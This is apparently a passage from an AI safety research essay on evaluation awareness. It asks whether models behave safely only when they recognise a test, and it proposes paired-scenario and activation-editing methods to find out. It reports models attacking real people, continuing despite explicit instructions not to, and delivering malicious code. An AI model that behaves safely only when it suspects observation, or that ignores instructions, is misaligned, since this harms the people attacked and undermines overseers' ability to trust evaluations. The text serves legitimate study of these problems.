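If Opus 5 behaved like Mythos 5 whenever it didn't recognize a test, m₀ would be 60%. To have an overall attack rate of 1%, it would then have to recognize the test in at least 98% of trials. If it recognized the test in only half of them, it would have attacked in at least 30% of trials.

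Recognition rates from another set of tests are well below 98%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during its own audits and found that recognition of a test had shaped a choice in 32% of the transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If the 32% figure applied to AISI's scenarios and Opus 5 had otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, Opus 5 would have attacked in about 41% of the trials instead of 1%. But Anthropic's audits used different scenarios, and AISI's may have been easier to recognize.

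The calculation also assumes that whether a model recognises a test is unrelated to how close it comes to misbehaving. A model might start to suspect a test when a harmful option appears, because the option looks planted. The trials without suspicion would then be those in which the model never came close to an attack, so their low rate of misbehaviour wouldn't be reassuring. For the same reason, sorting transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test isn't enough.

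A better comparison changes only how recognizable the test is.

1. Write two versions of each scenario with the same task, the same harmful opportunity and the same stakes. One contains several clues that it is a test, such as implausible names or a suspiciously convenient opportunity, and the other contains as few as possible.
2. Make a third version with neutral changes of the same length, as a placebo.
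3. Run the older and the newer model on all three.
4. Check that the clues worked, by looking for recognition in the model's written reasoning, in its answers to questions afterwards and in its activations.

The table shows invented results for the two readings.

| Misbehaviour | Older model | Newer model, if it is safer | Newer model, if it only recognizes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many clues | 58% | 1% | 1% |
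| Few clues | 60% | 2% | 45% |

If the model still often recognises that it is being evaluated when there are few clues, the comparison has failed, and a low rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that the fix holds. In earlier AISI work that measured recognition in its own right, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested both whether models tend to distinguish evaluations from real use and whether they can. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 measures how common recognition is but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This comparison would provide that estimate.

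Telling the model that a situation is real is a weaker approach, because testers can write that too. Järviniemi and colleagues tried something similar with a related belief, that the target of the attack was a real person. They replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the target was real and had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually replied that an attack would harm a real person. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

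Asking a model what it would do, or what it believes, is therefore no substitute for observing what it does. Five of the six other models in that experiment also attacked in situations where they had stated that an attack would cause harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, did not, and its written reasoning showed more suspicion that it was being tested.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly concludes that nothing in the simulation is real may see no harm in an attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's trials, but in 89% of them it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehaviour in a recognized simulation as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated, but they were real.

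### What internal evidence adds

A probe can detect that a model has recognised a test even when the model's output doesn't mention it, so probes are useful for checking whether a test has stayed hidden. A probe can't show that this recognition changed the model's behaviour, because a model can encode information without using it. Probes on text also often respond to something that accompanies their target rather than the target itself. Huang and colleagues faced this second problem when they trained probes to detect biased reasoning. Their first design compared prompts with and without extra guidance, so a probe could succeed by detecting the guidance. They then gave both versions guidance of the same form, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The probes distinguished the two with 97.8% accuracy, but they may have detected only whether the text contained encouragement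 or a warning.

Suppressing a direction is more informative, because it shows how the model behaves without that direction. Testers could find the direction that represents "this is a test", subtract it while the model works through a tempting scenario, and see whether misbehaviour rises. They would need to subtract random directions as a control and confirm that the model stops showing signs of recognizing the test. They should also suppress the direction in scenarios that the model doesn't recognize as tests. If misbehaviour rises there too, the edit has probably damaged the model's caution as well as its ability to recognize tests.

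An early experiment on text shows how this can work when the cue is well defined. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They split the language model's activations into many small features, and a person read examples of the text that activated each feature and marked the features that concerned gender. After they switched these features off, the classifier relied much less on gender and did far better on male nurses and female professors. They made the correction without any biographies that broke the correlation between gender and profession, but they needed such biographies to test whether the marked features were the ones that mattered.

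Karvonen and Marks edited the directions for race and gender in their hiring models instead of adding instructions. This kept the difference in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points, even with the realistic details that had made the instructions fail. The evidence that the fix worked was again behavioural and came from paired CVs.

Editing activations can substantially reduce a model's other abilities, and the loss varies from model to model. Huang and colleagues reduced biased answers by 26% to 32% by subtracting bias directions. When they ran the edited models on 25 standard tests of ability, Llama's scores barely fell, but Qwen's fell by up to 19 percentage points with the edit aimed at errors of judgment. Testers therefore have to measure the loss again for each model and each fault, even when the method is the same.
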